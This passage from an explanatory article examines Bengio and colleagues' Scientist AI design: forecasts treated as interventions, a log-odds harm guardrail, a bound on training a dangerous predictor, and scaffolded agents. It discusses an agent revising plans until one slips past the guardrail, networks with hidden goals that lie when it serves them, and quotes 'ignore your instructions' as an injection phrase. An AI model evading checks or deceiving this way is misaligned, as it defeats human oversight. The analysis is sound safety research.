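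The symmetry doesn't rule out pushing the marker towards 0, because 0 stays in the same place after the swap. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. It matters because a predictor usually gains from steering by making events predictable, whichever way they turn out. A score that rewarded the concert website equally for a guaranteed sell-out and a guaranteed failure would probably pass a test that only swapped the two. The explicit ban on rewarding consequences does exclude such a score, but the paper leaves the relation between the ban and the symmetry to future work.

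### Forecasts as interventions

Although training ignores the effects of published forecasts, the predictor must still be able to predict them. Bengio and colleagues have it treat each published forecast as an intervention, something set from outside. The operators can then ask how likely a bank run would be if they published a forecast of 70%. Publishing that forecast may change the predictor's estimate of what will happen next week, but it is not evidence about the bank's finances last week.

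The software scaffold around the predictor uses these answers to look for a fixed point, written *q*:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

Here *Q* is the predictor's estimate of the chance of *y* given *x*, and the "do" term means that the scaffold publishes *q*. If no forecast meets this condition, the scaffold can publish one that comes close.

If several forecasts meet this condition, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. For the bank, a rule that prefers the least harmful forecast would select 10% over 60% or 90%, and few people would object. But if two different election forecasts would each come true if published, any rule for choosing between them would help decide who wins, so the operators would do better to publish neither. Bengio and colleagues reply that the choice is at least visible, whereas a predictor trained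 on its deployed score would make it silently.

### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It compares the two estimates using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the harm happens to the probability that it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule works as follows.

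| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.10 | withhold |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.41 | release |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | release |

The rule is strict about rare harms but allows the last answer, even though it adds ten percentage points to the risk. Small increases can also accumulate. If ten releases each raised the log-odds by 0.4 and the effects added up, a 1% risk would grow to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must separately check or assume that the total stays acceptable, and suggest giving the system an overall risk budget. The rule also depends on withholding an answer being the cautious choice, which is doubtful for something like a flood warning.

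People have to define the harm. The paper doesn't explain how, but it argues that the definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and training never optimises against it.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

A guardrail is only as good as the predictor it relies on. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if the specified harm would become too much more likely when people used the predictor behind its own guardrail. They group predictors by loss, meaning how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior overall, and prove that at every step of training

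$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, among the randomly initialised predictors that training might start from. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share at any level. If at most one initial predictor in a trillion is dangerous at each level, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

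The proof is only a few lines long because the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. The paper also proves that the Bayesian posterior satisfies the symmetry requirement. It argues, without proof, that both terms in the bound are small, and acknowledges that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

The argument that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small depends on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could do severe psychological harm to 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

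Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure could be far too optimistic. If one predictor in a million generally underrates the harm done by flattery, it may make all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous share of predictors is then about one in a million. If training could multiply that share by 1,000, the bound would be one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues accept that their argument weakens if dangerous errors fall where the loss hardly penalises them.

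The argument for a small *C*<sub>bad</sub> is that nothing in training indicates which predictors are dangerous, so training could favour them only by accident. This is more convincing for elaborate plots than for simple bad habits, which training can easily favour for other reasons. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors with the same loss as the trained one. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

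The paper also offers a weaker result for readers who doubt these claims. If the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior as computing power grows, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, then the system becomes safe in the limit. This doesn't rule out a predictor that is dangerous at intermediate levels of computing power.

### Hidden goals and later retraining

Training might still produce a network that has its own goal and answers honestly except when a lie would serve that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to reveal its planning in its explanations or give coordinated false answers about harm. Training penalises false answers, and the bound is meant to cover any coordinated pattern that survives. They admit that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so people may be unable to find out everything it knows. The bound doesn't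 depend on solving that problem, but it does depend on deceptive networks being rare.

The world will also change once people use the predictor, so developers will want to retrain it. Bengio and colleagues allow them to add data from after deployment to the next training set, where it is treated like any other observation. The new predictor then learns about a world that the old one influenced, but training does not reward that influence.

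This answers the worry about direct rewards. But the ban on selecting predictors by their results must also cover a company's choice of designs from one generation to the next, so an auditor would have to inspect the company's decisions as well as its code. Retraining can still lead forecasts towards a bad fixed point without rewarding anyone, as in the bank example. The predictor may foresee such effects if it has learned what publishing a forecast does, and Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately setting up small cases for it to learn from.

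### Agents that use the predictor

*The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and means of acting on the world. The predictor is supposed to have only intelligence, but a scaffold can add goals and means of acting, and most customers want systems that act.

Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and a guardrail lets the agent proceed only if the risks are below set limits. An honest predictor would be very useful here, but an agent that keeps revising its plans until one passes is also searching for the predictor's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approved one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors were independent, an agent that tried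 3,000 harmful plans would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

Bengio and colleagues' argument does not cover the safety of such agents, deliberate misuse, harm from honest mistakes, or interactions between several predictors. It also excludes attacks through manipulated questions or training data, although they expect that separating claims from facts would help, because the system would record "ignore your instructions" as something somebody wrote.

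Their paper reports no experiments, and it sets out requirements for contextualisation but no algorithm that meets them. Lu and Bengio's later article still refers to Scientist AI's "design requirements". Bengio told 80,000 Hours that making a system honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. But the full design doesn't start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to train a new model from scratch. As a cheaper first test, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model with their objective and data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.
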